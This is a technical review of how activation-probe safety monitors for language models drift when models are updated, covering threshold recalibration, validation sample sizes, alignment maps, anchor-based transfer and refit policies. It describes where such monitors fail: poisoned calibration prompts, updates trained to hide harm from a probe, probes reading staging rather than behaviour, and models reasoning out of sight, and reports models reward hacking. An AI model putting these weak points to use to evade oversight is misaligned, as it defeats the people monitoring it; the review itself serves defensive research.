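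*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a way to keep the false-positive rate at every threshold stable when a security detector is updated. For each release, the method uses the detector's scores on benign samples to convert raw scores to a fixed scale, on which a threshold of 0.3 always corresponds to a false-positive rate of 1% and 0.5 to 0.1%. Systems that depend on the detector can then keep their thresholds when the model changes. In a test on card fraud, the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate flagged 1.02% of new legitimate transactions.

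The stored prompts have to resemble the traffic the monitor will process. According to Shire and Kim, *The base case* found that resetting the threshold restored the false-alarm rate only when the benign inputs came from the population used to validate the original threshold. A mismatch between the two can make a threshold miss its target even without an update. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) set thresholds for monitors of a language-model agent to raise false alarms in 10% of cases, but the monitors raised them in 18.7% to 20.0% of new test cases with the same model.

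Recent live traffic is an unreliable basis for resetting the threshold because it contains an unknown share of harmful requests. One method keeps flagging the same share of traffic as before the update. In the example with normally distributed scores, a threshold of 2.33 flags 1.74% of traffic when 1% of requests are harmful. If the harmful share rises to 5% and the monitor still flags 1.74%, the threshold has to rise to about 3.4, and detection falls from 75% to 34%. Shire and Kim measured the same effect on Aegis 2.0, where detection fell to between 0.205 and 0.229 when 5% of prompts after the update were harmful instead of 1%.

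Recomputing the probe's standardisation on live traffic is worse. The probe's training set was half harmful, so benign prompts fell on the harmless side of its average. Subtracting the average of mostly benign traffic moves them to the centre and raises their scores. On Aegis 2.0, this produced 4.7 to 9.8 times the intended false-positive rate.

### How many benign prompts it takes

A 1% threshold chosen from 1,000 prompts depends on about ten of them. Berlin gives a rule of thumb for the number of benign examples needed to measure a false-positive rate $p$ to within a relative error $r$ about 95% of the time,

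$$n \approx \frac{4}{r^2p}.$$

Measuring a rate of 1% to within a quarter of its value takes about 6,400 prompts. With 1,000 prompts, the error can be 63% of that value, so a measured rate of 1.5% is weak evidence of a change.

Shire and Kim's results show this noise too. They measured how far the updated model's false-positive rate was from its target. They compared this error with the old model's error on prompts that weren't used to set the threshold. At a 1% target, the new model's error was clearly larger in only two of the seven updates tested on Aegis 2.0. At 5%, where the threshold depends on more prompts, it was clearly larger in six. The reduced noise doesn't account for all of this difference, which Shire and Kim don't fully understand.

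A team may also want a guarantee that the true rate is no higher than its target $\alpha$. Gao gives the minimum number of independent benign cases for this. The strictest threshold that the data can supply is the highest benign score, with an alarm only above it. This is too low only if all $m$ scores happen to fall below the true cutoff, which has a probability of $(1-\alpha)^m$. To keep that chance at or below $\delta$,

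$$m \ge \frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

At 95% confidence, showing that the false alarm rate is no more than 5% takes at least 59 benign cases, and showing that it is no more than 1% takes at least 299. With only that many cases, the threshold has to be set at the highest benign score, where the monitor may catch little.

### Why a restored false-positive rate says nothing about detection

These calculations use no harmful prompts, so they don't measure detection. Suppose an update leaves the benign scores unchanged but lowers the mean harmful score from 3 to 2. Re-setting the threshold gives 2.33 again, and the false-positive rate is still exactly 1%, but detection drops from 75% to 37%. Berlin treats detection as a separate question because a detector can have a perfectly calibrated false-positive rate and still catch almost nothing.

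Mistral-7B shows a mild version of this. The probe caught 39.6% of the harmful Aegis prompts before the update and 79.1% afterward with the old threshold. With the threshold back at 1%, it caught 35.1%. On WildGuardMix, detection fell from 71.3% to 62.6%. In the other first-phase cells, detection stayed close to its old level or rose.

*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) uses artificial scores to separate the effect of a shift in the scores from the effect of a weaker signal relative to the noise. A pure shift left AUROC unchanged but lowered accuracy at a fixed threshold from 0.735 to 0.550, close to guessing. Refitting the threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17% to 37% of the accuracy lost to a weaker signal.

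To tell which has happened, Varshney recommends regressing the new scores on the old ones for the same prompts. If the points lie close to a rising straight line, the probe still ranks the prompts in much the same order, and a new threshold can repair the monitor. If they scatter widely, the probe may have lost information that no threshold can restore. The regression has to include harmful prompts, because the benign scores could stay on a line even if the harmful scores had moved closer to them. To measure the detection rate, the team has to run labelled harmful prompts through the updated model and count how many reach the new threshold.

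## Carrying a monitor to another model with maps and anchors

A team can sometimes reuse an old probe without new labels by converting the new model's activations into a form the probe can use. After fine-tuning, this conversion usually restores the ranking of prompts but not the false-positive rate. Between separately trained models, the conversion works well for some properties and fails completely for others, even when a newly trained probe succeeds.

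### Alignment maps

An alignment map is a function that carries the new model's activations into the old model's coordinates. To fit one, the team runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models, records the activations as the rows of $X_{\text{old}}$ and $X_{\text{new}}$, and subtracts each column's mean. Ridge regression then looks for any linear map that turns the new activations into the old ones, with a penalty on large entries:

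$$\min_A\; \lVert X_{\text{new}}A - X_{\text{old}}\rVert_F^2 + \lambda\lVert A\rVert_F^2.$$

Orthogonal Procrustes, the fit behind the distance of the same name, drops the penalty and allows only rotations and reflections:

$$\min_{Q^\top Q = I}\; \lVert X_{\text{new}}Q - X_{\text{old}}\rVert_F^2.$$

Procrustes is the natural choice if the residual stream has only rotated, but it can't correct stretching. Ridge regression can, but it has more parameters to fit. At a width of 4,096, $A$ has 16.8 million entries, while 1,000 prompts provide only 4.1 million target values for fitting them.

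A single probe doesn't need all of $A$. Let $w$ be the old probe's weight vector, with its standardisation folded in. The probe gives a mapped activation $xA$ the score $xAw$, so the map just replaces $w$ by $Aw$. Inserting the solution of the ridge problem gives

$$Aw = (X_{\text{new}}^\top X_{\text{new}} + \lambda I)^{-1}X_{\text{new}}^\top\,(X_{\text{old}}w).$$

The last factor lists the old probe's scores on the old model, so the expression is the ridge regression that predicts those scores from the new model's activations. "Label-free" alignment therefore amounts to training a new linear probe to imitate the old one. The new probe inherits the old one's mistakes and learns little about kinds of prompt missing from the alignment set.

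### Repairing probes after fine-tuning

Duan tried alignment maps on 216 cells covering three updates and the four monitors from the earlier benchmark. Each map was specific to one model, update and layer, and was fitted on prompts separate from the test prompts. In 105 cells, the frozen probe hadn't deteriorated enough to need repair. The maps repaired it in all of the other 111.

A cell counted as repaired if the map recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought it above 0.70. The second condition is lenient, since a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.85 would meet it without repair. The recovered scores are more convincing. Privacy probes needed repair in 51 of 54 cells, and afterwards their AUROC was 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 on the original model. Harmfulness probes needed repair in 27 of 54 cells and afterwards scored 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951 on the original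 model.

Duan also ran two controls. One replaced the map with a random rotation, and the other fitted the map on shuffled pairs, which matched each new activation with the old activation from the wrong prompt. Under both controls, the probes performed much worse than with no repair. The repair therefore depends on matching the two models prompt by prompt. However, a map fitted on correct pairs can learn the property from the old probe's scores, so the controls don't show that the two models arrange the property in the same way.

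### A repaired ranking with the wrong alarm rate

Duan doesn't specify how the maps were fitted, so Shire and Kim tested both ridge and Procrustes. They fitted each map on 1,000 stored benign prompts, kept the probe and its 1% threshold unchanged, and checked whether the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of its target. They did this for nine cells from their first phase, nine updates from their second, and nine LoRA fine-tunes of Mistral-7B.

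| Test set | Ridge: rate off target | Procrustes: rate off target |
|---|---|---|
| First phase | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Second phase | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| LoRA fine-tunes | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

AUROC stayed high with every map, but none of the frozen probes had lost enough AUROC to need repair. Without any map, the false-positive rate at the frozen threshold had also changed by less than a factor of 1.3 in six of the nine second-phase updates. So the ridge map seems to have broken thresholds that were still working.

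One likely reason is shrinkage, meaning that ridge predictions usually vary less than the values they predict, especially when there are fewer prompts than dimensions. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, a map that shrank all scores by 20% would cut the share of benign prompts flagged from 1% to 0.18%. The monitor would also miss many more harmful prompts.

Shrinkage may not be the whole explanation. In an earlier run, Shire and Kim predicted that Procrustes would keep the spread of the scores within 5% of the original, but it did not. The choice of prompts also matters. When they fitted a ridge map for first-phase updates on about 5,000 prompts, including harmful ones, the map was not clearly worse than using the monitor unchanged in any of seven model pairs.

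A team that uses a map should therefore set a new threshold on the mapped scores, preferably with benign prompts that it didn't use to fit the map. If the ranking is intact, re-setting the threshold alone is simpler. The advantage of a map is that it is harder to sabotage. Ten high-scoring harmful prompts hidden among the 1,000 stored prompts raised a re-set threshold so much that the monitor caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. The same kind of contamination, at up to 1% of the prompts, changed a mapped probe's false-positive rate by a factor of two or more in only 5 of 162 cells.

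Ranking isn't always fully recoverable either. Shire and Kim describe an anonymous submission from October 2026, *Fighting the drift*, which tracked frozen probes through the post-training of OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3-4B. By their account, alignment closed much of the gap between the frozen probe and a refitted one, but sometimes it performed worse than the refitted probe, or even worse than the frozen one.

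### Maps between separately trained models

Alignment maps can also connect models that share no weights. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) used ridge regression to carry probes for five concepts from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B, where their AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.97. The sentiment probe scored 0.975 on Qwen and 0.972 on Mistral.

The amount of alignment data made a large difference. In a test with Qwen-14B, which is 5,120 dimensions wide, increasing the data from about 5,000 to 76,000 pairs of activations raised the mean AUROC from 0.763 to 0.873. The larger set had about 15 pairs per dimension, while the 1,000 prompts in Shire and Kim's test amounted to only about a quarter of a prompt per dimension.

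The transfer from Qwen to Mistral is consistent with the two models sharing a concept structure, but it is weak evidence that they do. A ridge map only requires that Mistral's activations predict the Qwen probe's scores. If sentiment is linearly readable in both models, a map fitted on enough data can transfer the probe even if the distances and angles between texts are quite different in the two models.

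When two models have different depths, it isn't obvious which layers to connect. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) learns the correspondence between layers and tests it on 42 model pairs by running the receiving model's own probe on the transferred activations. One version chooses the receiving model's probe with the highest AUROC after alignment, which requires labelled examples, so that version is no longer label-free.

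### Model stitching

In model stitching, the lower layers of one network process an input, a small trained adapter converts the result, and the upper layers of another network produce the output. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak used this in 2021 to compare networks. If $f_{\text{lower}}$ and $g_{\text{upper}}$ are the two halves and $S$ is the adapter, the stitched network computes

$$g_{\text{upper}}\big(S(f_{\text{lower}}(x))\big).$$

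Training adjusts only $S$, to make the final output correct rather than to reproduce the second network's activations. Stitching therefore tests whether the second network can use what the first has computed.

The test is not very informative unless the adapter is simple. A flexible adapter could compute the answer itself and then produce whatever activation makes the upper layers output that answer. If the task is to classify ten kinds of object, an adapter that can identify the object from the first network's activations needs only ten stored activations of the second network, one for each kind. The stitched network would then be accurate even if the two representations had nothing in common except the ten categories.

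### Angles to shared anchors

Relative representations avoid fitting a map altogether. Moschella and colleagues (2023) describe each input by its similarity to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. If $h(x)$ is a model's activation for input $x$ and the anchors are $a_1,\dots,a_k$, one can use the angles

$$r_i(x) = \arccos\frac{h(x)\cdot h(a_i)}{\lVert h(x)\rVert\,\lVert h(a_i)\rVert}.$$

Each model computes its own activations for the anchors. An input is then represented by a list whose $i$-th number is the angle between its activation and that of anchor $i$. Models of any width produce lists of the same length, so a probe trained on one model's lists can run on another's.

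The following example has two dimensions and two anchors.

| Change to all activations | Input | Anchor 1 | Anchor 2 | Angle to anchor 1 | Angle to anchor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (2, 2) | (3, 0) | (−1, 1) | 45° | 90° |
| rotation by 90° | (−2, 2) | (0, 3) | (−1, −1) | 45° | 90° |
| first coordinate doubled | (4, 2) | (6, 0) | (−2, 1) | 27° | 127° |
| shift by (2, 0) | (4, 2) | (5, 0) | (1, 1) | 27° | 18° |

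The rotation leaves both angles unchanged, but stretching and shifting change them. Anchors therefore work only if the two models arrange the inputs at similar angles, whereas a ridge map could correct for stretching.

Bakker and Louizos turned this into a method for moving monitors between language models. They join the activations from all layers into one vector (131,072 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B) and compute the angles between these vectors, which removes the need to match layers. They don't rescale the layers first, so layers with larger activations affect the angles more. Most of their tests use 300 or 600 anchors, and on their trivia questions 100 anchors worked about as well as 400.

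### Anchored probes between language models

Bakker and Louizos moved raw probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.480 on trivia questions and 0.497 on safety. Individual results ranged from 0.196 to 0.695, so one probe is not enough to judge a transfer. With anchors, the trivia average for the same pair rose to 0.940.

The main experiments covered three kinds of task:

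- Trivia: the probe predicts, just before the model answers a multiple-choice question, which option the model will choose or which one is correct.
- Safety: the model replies to prompts from BeaverTails or Toxic-chat, and the probe predicts whether Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, would call the exchange unsafe.
- Mathematics: after 128 tokens of a solution, the probe predicts whether the final answer will be correct.

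For trivia and safety, each of six models served in turn as the new model. The researchers chose whichever probe from the other five models transferred best among those five, so they used no labels from the new model. The mathematics tests used a separate pool of four models. The table compares the transferred probes with probes trained on the new model itself.

| Task | New raw probe | New anchored probe | Transferred anchored probe |
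|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, MMLU (two options) | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Correct answer, TruthfulQA (two options) | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Unsafe reply, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe reply, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Correct solution, MATH-500 | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

On average, the transferred probes kept 99.1% of the new anchored probe's advantage over guessing when predicting the model's choice, 90.7% for the correct trivia answer, 88.1% for mathematics and 85.0% for safety. The losses were larger at low false-positive rates. At a 10% false-positive rate on BeaverTails, a new anchored probe caught 82.0% of unsafe replies, while a transferred one caught 63.5%. These figures assume the right threshold for the new model, so a monitor that also kept its old threshold could do worse.

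The researchers then tried models from outside the pool. Trivia transfer held up well, with an average AUROC of 0.902 to 0.944 for the correct answer. Safety transfer was much less reliable:

| Outside model | BeaverTails, new probe | BeaverTails, transferred | Toxic-chat, new probe | Toxic-chat, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.951 | 0.792 | 0.896 | 0.876 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.856 | 0.630 | 0.869 | 0.726 |
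| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.852 | 0.575 | 0.731 | 0.669 |

The BeaverTails figures are very noisy because these models gave unsafe replies to only 1.0% to 4.8% of the prompts, or about 2 to 10 in a test set of 200. On Toxic-chat, where about a tenth of the replies were unsafe, the results still ranged from almost no loss to a substantial one.

The transferred probe failed most clearly in mathematics. On GPT-OSS-20B, it had an AUROC of 0.524, barely above chance, while a probe trained on that model reached 0.787.

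Anchors may also help after an ordinary update. After Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on refusals, raw probes lost 0.048 to 0.081 in AUROC, while anchored probes that combined six layers lost at most 0.012. But anchored probes on single layers lost 0.065 to 0.130, more than the raw ones. Much of the benefit may therefore come from combining layers rather than from using angles.

### Why transfer can fail when the property is readable

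A probe learns whatever separates the classes in its own model, which may not be the property it is meant to detect. The trivia results suggest an example, in which a probe for the correct answer instead reads the model's choice. Such a probe could do well in an accurate model, where the two are nearly always the same. If the model is right 95% of the time and both options are equally common, a probe that reads only the choice has an AUROC of about 0.95. On a model that is right 56% of the time, the same probe's AUROC would be about 0.56.

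This is close to what happened with Llama-3.2-3B, which answered only 55.8% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly. Probes from the other models had a mean AUROC of 0.464 on it, although a probe trained on Llama-3.2-3B itself did well. Across 36 combinations of model and trivia dataset, the new model's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.976 with how well probes transferred to it. Bakker and Louizos don't test this explanation, but it would also fit the fact that the model's choice transferred almost perfectly.

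Transfer can also work in only one direction. On MMLU, a probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters reached an AUROC of 0.948 on the 70-billion-parameter version, close to the 0.960 of a probe trained on the larger model. A probe moved from the larger model to the smaller one reached 0.505, which is about chance. The smaller model may lack distinctions that the larger model's probe relies on, and even a probe trained on the smaller model reached only 0.682 there.

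It's less clear what went wrong with mathematics on GPT-OSS-20B. It was the only model in that test with a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through a few of many subnetworks, but its training also differed from that of the others. The probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B also used angles to anchors, so the anchors preserved the information, but the decision rule learned on the other models was wrong for this one.

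### What successful transfer shows

Successful transfer with anchors is stronger evidence of shared structure than success with a ridge map, because nothing is fitted to the new model. Bakker and Louizos supported this with an experiment in which they hid which anchor was which and tried to pair two models' 600 anchors using only the distances between anchors within each model. This identified 20.7% of the anchors correctly, compared with 0.16% for random pairings. Safety probes had an average AUROC of 0.790 with the recovered pairing, 0.832 with the true one and 0.548 with random ones. But the method identified only 5% to 10% of the anchors for models from different families.

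As with CKA, some of the agreement may come from similarities between the texts. The safety labels also come from a classifier that reads only the text. A useful baseline would be an anchored probe that uses similarities between the raw texts instead of between activations. If it transferred equally well, the safety results would be little evidence of what the models have in common internally.

### Compared with refitting on labels

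When a team has enough labelled examples, refitting is usually safer. A new probe can find the property wherever the new model represents it, as on GPT-OSS-20B, and the labels also let the team measure detection. Neither refitting nor a map can restore information the new model has lost.

Maps and anchors are most useful when labels are scarce. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, probes transferred without labels reached 0.93 to 0.97 in a comparison with probes trained from scratch, and often matched or beat new probes trained on 500 labelled examples. Adapting the transferred probes with 25 labels usually didn't improve them. A team with only a few dozen labels may therefore do better to transfer the old probe and save the labels for testing it.

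## What must hold before a monitor is trusted on a new model

A monitor that passed its tests on one set of weights can fail on the next if any of five conditions doesn't hold. The new model has to represent the property in a form that a probe can read, and the monitor's own probe has to read it. The threshold has to give acceptable error rates on the traffic the monitor will run on, and the property has to accompany the behaviour the team is worried about. The result also shouldn't depend on the seed that produced the probe.

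### Is the property still readable?

The direct test is to fit a new probe on the new model's activations and score it on held-out labelled prompts. A model can fail this test even when its answers look correct. The distilled networks, for example, still named birds correctly but had lost most of the information about crest colour.

A team can skip fitting a new probe if its old linear probe still separates the two classes, because that already proves the property is linearly readable. A new probe is mainly useful for diagnosing why the old one failed. In Duan's benchmark, most failures came from the probe's direction rather than a missing property.

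### Does the frozen probe still read it?

To test whether the old probe still works, the team runs its labelled prompts through the new model and compares the old probe's results with those of a probe trained on the new model. A rotated residual stream is the clearest example of only this condition failing, because the rotation changes nothing but the coordinates.

AUROC can hide part of the damage because it averages over all false-positive rates. For Duan's high-stakes probes, the median change in AUROC was −0.014, but the median change in detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate was −0.117. It makes sense to compare detection at the false-positive rate the team intends to use, with the threshold re-set on the new scores so that a shift in scores alone isn't mistaken for worse ranking. The −0.117 figure is uncertain because Duan's test sets had at most about 150 benign prompts, so a 1%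 rate depends on one or two of them.

### Does the threshold give the intended rates?

Counting alarms on benign and harmful prompts tests the threshold. The base-to-instruct update of Mistral-7B failed only this test, with many more false alarms but almost the same AUROC. The count has to use the deployed threshold because the result can depend on the target false-positive rate. In the study by Shire and Kim, the false-positive rate changed by at least a factor of two in 11 of 18 cells with a 1% target, but five of those 11 changed by less than that with a 5% target.

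The validation prompts also have to resemble the traffic, even if the model hasn't changed. Kramár and colleagues trained probes, mostly without long prompts, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. One design flagged 1.1% of short benign prompts but 82.1% of long ones, which contained whole code repositories. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of attacks inside long prompts, presumably because the surrounding code diluted the harmful request. If a new release accepts longer prompts, the old validation may no longer apply, even if the activations have barely drifted.

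### Does the property still track the behaviour?

Unlike a monitor for harmful requests, which only has to recognise requests, a monitor for the model's own conduct has to predict what the model does. The team therefore needs examples labelled with the new model's actions, not just the situation.

Fomin, David and LeVi, in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, tested whether probes could predict harmful actions before the model took them. Their probes on Llama-3.1-8B identified a prompt's topic area almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for future behaviour reached only 0.801, and its accuracy was 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. Training on one topic area and testing on another gave no improvement in five of six combinations.

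They also built a direction that perfectly separated a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from its base model, with an AUROC of 1.000, but the direction's score never crossed its threshold in 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe course of action. A lower threshold might have caught some of these cases, so the Llama result is the clearer example of a probe that detects the situation well but the behaviour poorly.

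An update can also break this link while the probe continues to work. Shire and Kim describe a concurrent submission on compressed models, which found that a frozen probe could still recognise harmful requests, but that this did not guarantee the compressed model would still refuse them. A team that took a working probe as evidence that the model behaves well could therefore be wrong.

### Does the result depend on one tool seed?

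Refitting the probe from several seeds, or on several subsamples of the training prompts, shows how much the result owes to luck. Kramár and colleagues compared 100 seeds per design by their test loss, a weighted average of error rates:

| Probe design | Median seed | Seed with the best validation loss | Best seed on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over tokens | 0.064 | 0.062 | 0.061 |
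| Linear, highest moving average | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.047 |
| Attention with 20 heads, highest score per head | 0.076 | 0.045 | 0.022 |

The seed hardly matters for the first design, but the third design's loss is more than three times as high at the median seed as at the best one. Choosing by validation loss helped the third design a lot and made the second slightly worse.

If a team has used fresh data to test the exact probe it deploys, differences between seeds can't invalidate that result. Those differences still matter for inputs that the tests didn't cover, and for any claim that a direction or an SAE latent is a feature of the model. They also matter to a team that refits its probe at every release, because each refit can produce a different probe.

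### Which stability each use needs

Suppose a company serves network A and has a probe that meets all these conditions on A. Someone then trains network B with the same recipe but a different model seed, and finds that the property sits in a different layer or that no linear probe can read it. The company can still rely on its probe, because its users talk to A. Monitoring a deployed model requires fresh validation on the weights in service, not agreement across model seeds.

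Claims about many models need evidence from several independently trained models. Examples are "linear probes can detect deception in language models" and "this training recipe makes harmful requests easy to detect". For such claims, each independently trained model counts as one observation, and extra prompts or tool seeds don't add any.

| Use | What has to be stable | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
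| Monitoring the current weights | nothing across models | labelled tests on those weights |
| Keeping the old probe after an update | the direction it reads, from the old weights to the new | the old probe's results on the new weights |
| Expecting a finding to hold for a successor | the finding itself, across earlier successors | tests on several past updates of the same kind |
| Claiming that a method works in general | success of the method across model seeds and designs | separate tests on many independently trained models |

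The last two rows require many independent models. If a method works on all ten of ten such models, its failure rate on similar models could still be as high as 26%, with 95% confidence. If it works on all 25, the number the MultiBERTs provide, the bound is 11%, and lowering it to 5% takes 59 models without a failure. These bounds also assume independent draws from a fixed population, which real releases are not, because developers keep changing how they train.

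Duan's benchmark has 2,520 cells but covers only two models, so it is much better evidence about those two than about any other. Duan also trained the safety adapter from three seeds, and the median change in AUROC differed by at most 0.024 between seeds.

Evidence from earlier updates to a model is useful only if its successor continues training from the old weights. If the successor comes from a new pretraining run, the team needs evidence from different model seeds or separately trained models.

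### How many examples validation takes

Gao's calculation of the minimum number of benign cases works for missed harmful prompts as well. If a monitor misses none of $n$ independent harmful prompts, the upper bound on its miss rate, with 95% confidence, is

$$m = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Harmful prompts tested, none missed | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
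| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A single miss among 300 raises the bound from 1.0% to about 1.6%. Many of the probes discussed so far miss far more than 1% of harmful prompts at a strict threshold, so the team often can't expect a perfect score and has to estimate the detection rate instead.

The false positive rate must also be estimated. Estimating a rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points takes 10,000 benign prompts by Berlin's rule of thumb, or about 9,500 without the rule's rounding. Benign prompts are plentiful, so the main difficulty is making sure that they really are benign and come from the right population.

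Attack examples are scarcer than benign ones in the test sets from Kramár and colleagues. Their main probe flagged 0.7% of 33,132 short benign prompts, with a margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points. It missed 42.5% of 431 attacks that a language model had disguised as stories, with a margin of almost 5 points.

All these calculations assume that the examples are independent. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes for bioweapons requests on about 4,000 harmful prompts made by rewording a fixed set of questions, for instance in other languages or ciphers. If a probe tends to miss every version of the same question, 4,000 prompts made from 100 questions may provide little more information than 100 independent prompts.

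### When the behaviour is too rare to test

The most serious behaviours may be too rare for fresh validation. If a model tries to sabotage its operator's work once in 100,000 conversations, finding 300 real cases would take about 30 million conversations, and someone would have to recognise the cases without the monitor's help. The team might have to use evidence from other models instead, and would then depend on the stability across models that fresh validation was supposed to make unnecessary.

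This objection is weak for harmful requests because they don't depend on the model. A team can write them once and reuse them for every release. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model generate about 35,000 harmful training prompts and also tested on 2,500 prompts from people who had succeeded in getting harmful answers out of a different model. Some model misbehaviour is also common. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that three open models gamed their tasks in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and benchmark. At 50%, 600 attempts would yield about 300 positives.

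Running the same prompts through the old and new models also lets the team measure a change more precisely with a small set of positives. For example, a monitor might catch 80 of 100 harmful prompts before an update and 70 afterwards. If the two results came from separate sets of 100, the 95% interval for the drop would run from −2 to 22 percentage points, which is consistent with no change. If they came from the same 100 prompts, and the monitor stopped catching 12 and started catching 2, the interval would be about 3 to 17 points, so the drop would probably be real.

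Shire and Kim tried something similar with 47 to 99 labelled prompts for each of three kinds of harm. They trained updates to hide one kind of harm from the probe. Checks on overall AUROC and on benign scores missed some of these updates, but the small labelled sets revealed every large drop under the stronger version of the attack. The sets were much less useful for measuring the size of a drop, with estimates within a factor of 1.5 in only five of nine cases. The researchers also designed the check after seeing the attack's results.

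The objection is strongest for rare behavior by the model itself, such as sabotage. A team can stage situations that provoke it, or train a model to misbehave on purpose, but the activations in a staged case may differ from those in a real one. The results from Fomin and colleagues suggest that a probe can learn to detect the staging, and a team cannot rule this out by adding more staged examples.

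The objection is partly right. The team can't justify its confidence from the deployed weights alone, and it needs evidence from other models that success on staged cases predicts success on real ones. But that evidence concerns the testing method, not the probe, so different models still don't need to share directions. Until such evidence exists, the monitor's alarms can be useful because people can investigate each one, but no one should take the absence of an alarm as reassurance.

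### What developers describe

Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the deployment of misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. They fitted their experimental probes to Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading activations from halfway through the network. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors on the validation data, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a legitimate security question. This threshold depends on both the company's priorities and one model's scores, so a team would have to recompute it for a new model even if the priorities stayed the same.

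At Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues likewise trained their probes on the activations of the model they wanted to guard, a member of the Claude 3 Sonnet family. The attacks in their tests came from people who had targeted Claude 3.5 models and didn't know about the probes. The researchers caution that probes could hold up less well against attacks aimed directly at them. When a monitor is revalidated for a new release, attacks that worked against the old one may also be a poor sample of what people will try.

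Anthropic has since put more emphasis on reading activations. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a model's written reasoning may become less informative as the model does more of the work internally. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Text-based monitoring can therefore get worse between releases too, which makes it a less dependable fallback when a probe fails.

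Some tools, by design, must be rebuilt for each model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together, one to describe the model's activations in words and the other to reconstruct the activations from that description. They built such pairs for three Claude models and used one in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Training a pair takes far more compute than fitting a probe, and the result is an auditing tool rather than a monitor with a threshold.

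Goodfire detects reward hacking with a direction computed as the difference between average activations on sets of simple synthetic code examples. The company reports that its probes catch cases missed by monitors that read the model's written reasoning. Recomputing the direction for a new model takes little work because the same examples can be reused, but someone still has to check that the new direction detects real cases.

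These results show that fitting a probe to the particular model it will monitor is normal practice, but they leave open whether a company refits its deployed probes at every release or keeps the old ones and rechecks them.

### Refit, recheck or port

Refitting the monitor at every release is the most dependable policy when the labels describe the input. Training a linear probe takes very little compute once the team has recorded the activations, and Kramár and colleagues used only 3,175 training prompts. Including long prompts in training took 22 times as much compute. Testing on long prompts takes a lot of compute under any policy. Their 812 long benign test prompts average more than 900,000 tokens, so one pass processes over 730 million tokens.

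The main risk of refitting is that the new probe learns a different cue from the old one and makes new mistakes on rare inputs, even though its average score is the same. If the labels describe the model's beliefs or behaviour, they may also be out of date for the new model. Both problems require testing, and a team with few positive examples has to split those examples between training and testing.

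If a team freezes the probe and rechecks it, all the labelled examples can be used for testing. The easiest part of the check is to run about 1,000 stored benign prompts through the new model once, which is enough to notice a large change in the false-positive rate. A team that kept only the prompts' scores can't do this. In Shire and Kim's study, new probes usually improved AUROC by less than 0.01 after public updates, so frozen probes would usually have ranked examples almost as well.

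Duan's results are less favourable to freezing the monitor, and the paper recommends revalidating after any fine-tuning and spot-checking after quantisation. A team following this policy may test only on benign prompts, because they are easy to collect, and miss a drop in detection.

A team can apply a portable monitor, such as a probe on angles to shared anchors, to a new model without labels from that model, even if the two models differ in width. But the same method that transferred well for trivia was close to chance for mathematics on GPT-OSS-20B, so the team still needs labelled tests on the new model to tell whether the monitor works there.

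| | Refit | Freeze and recheck | Portable monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels needed | for training and testing | for testing | for testing |
| Works if the width changes | yes | no | yes |
| Main risk | new mistakes on rare inputs, outdated labels | unnoticed loss of detection | a decision rule that doesn't suit the new model |
| Most suitable for | harmful requests with many stored examples | small updates, or very few positives | the first days of an entirely new model |

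The policies can also complement each other. A probe adds so little computation that a team can run the old and new probes side by side and have people label the prompts that the two classify differently, where new mistakes are probably concentrated.

A separate text classifier offers some protection while this work is under way, because it doesn't read the updated model's activations. Kramár and colleagues sent the prompts with intermediate probe scores, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash and got a lower error rate than with either classifier alone. After an update, a team could temporarily send a larger share. But as Cunningham and colleagues point out about two-stage systems in general, the second classifier never receives prompts that the first has cleared. If an update lowers the probe's scores on harmful prompts, the text classifier can't compensate unless the team also sends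 it a random sample of the prompts that the probe scores as safe.
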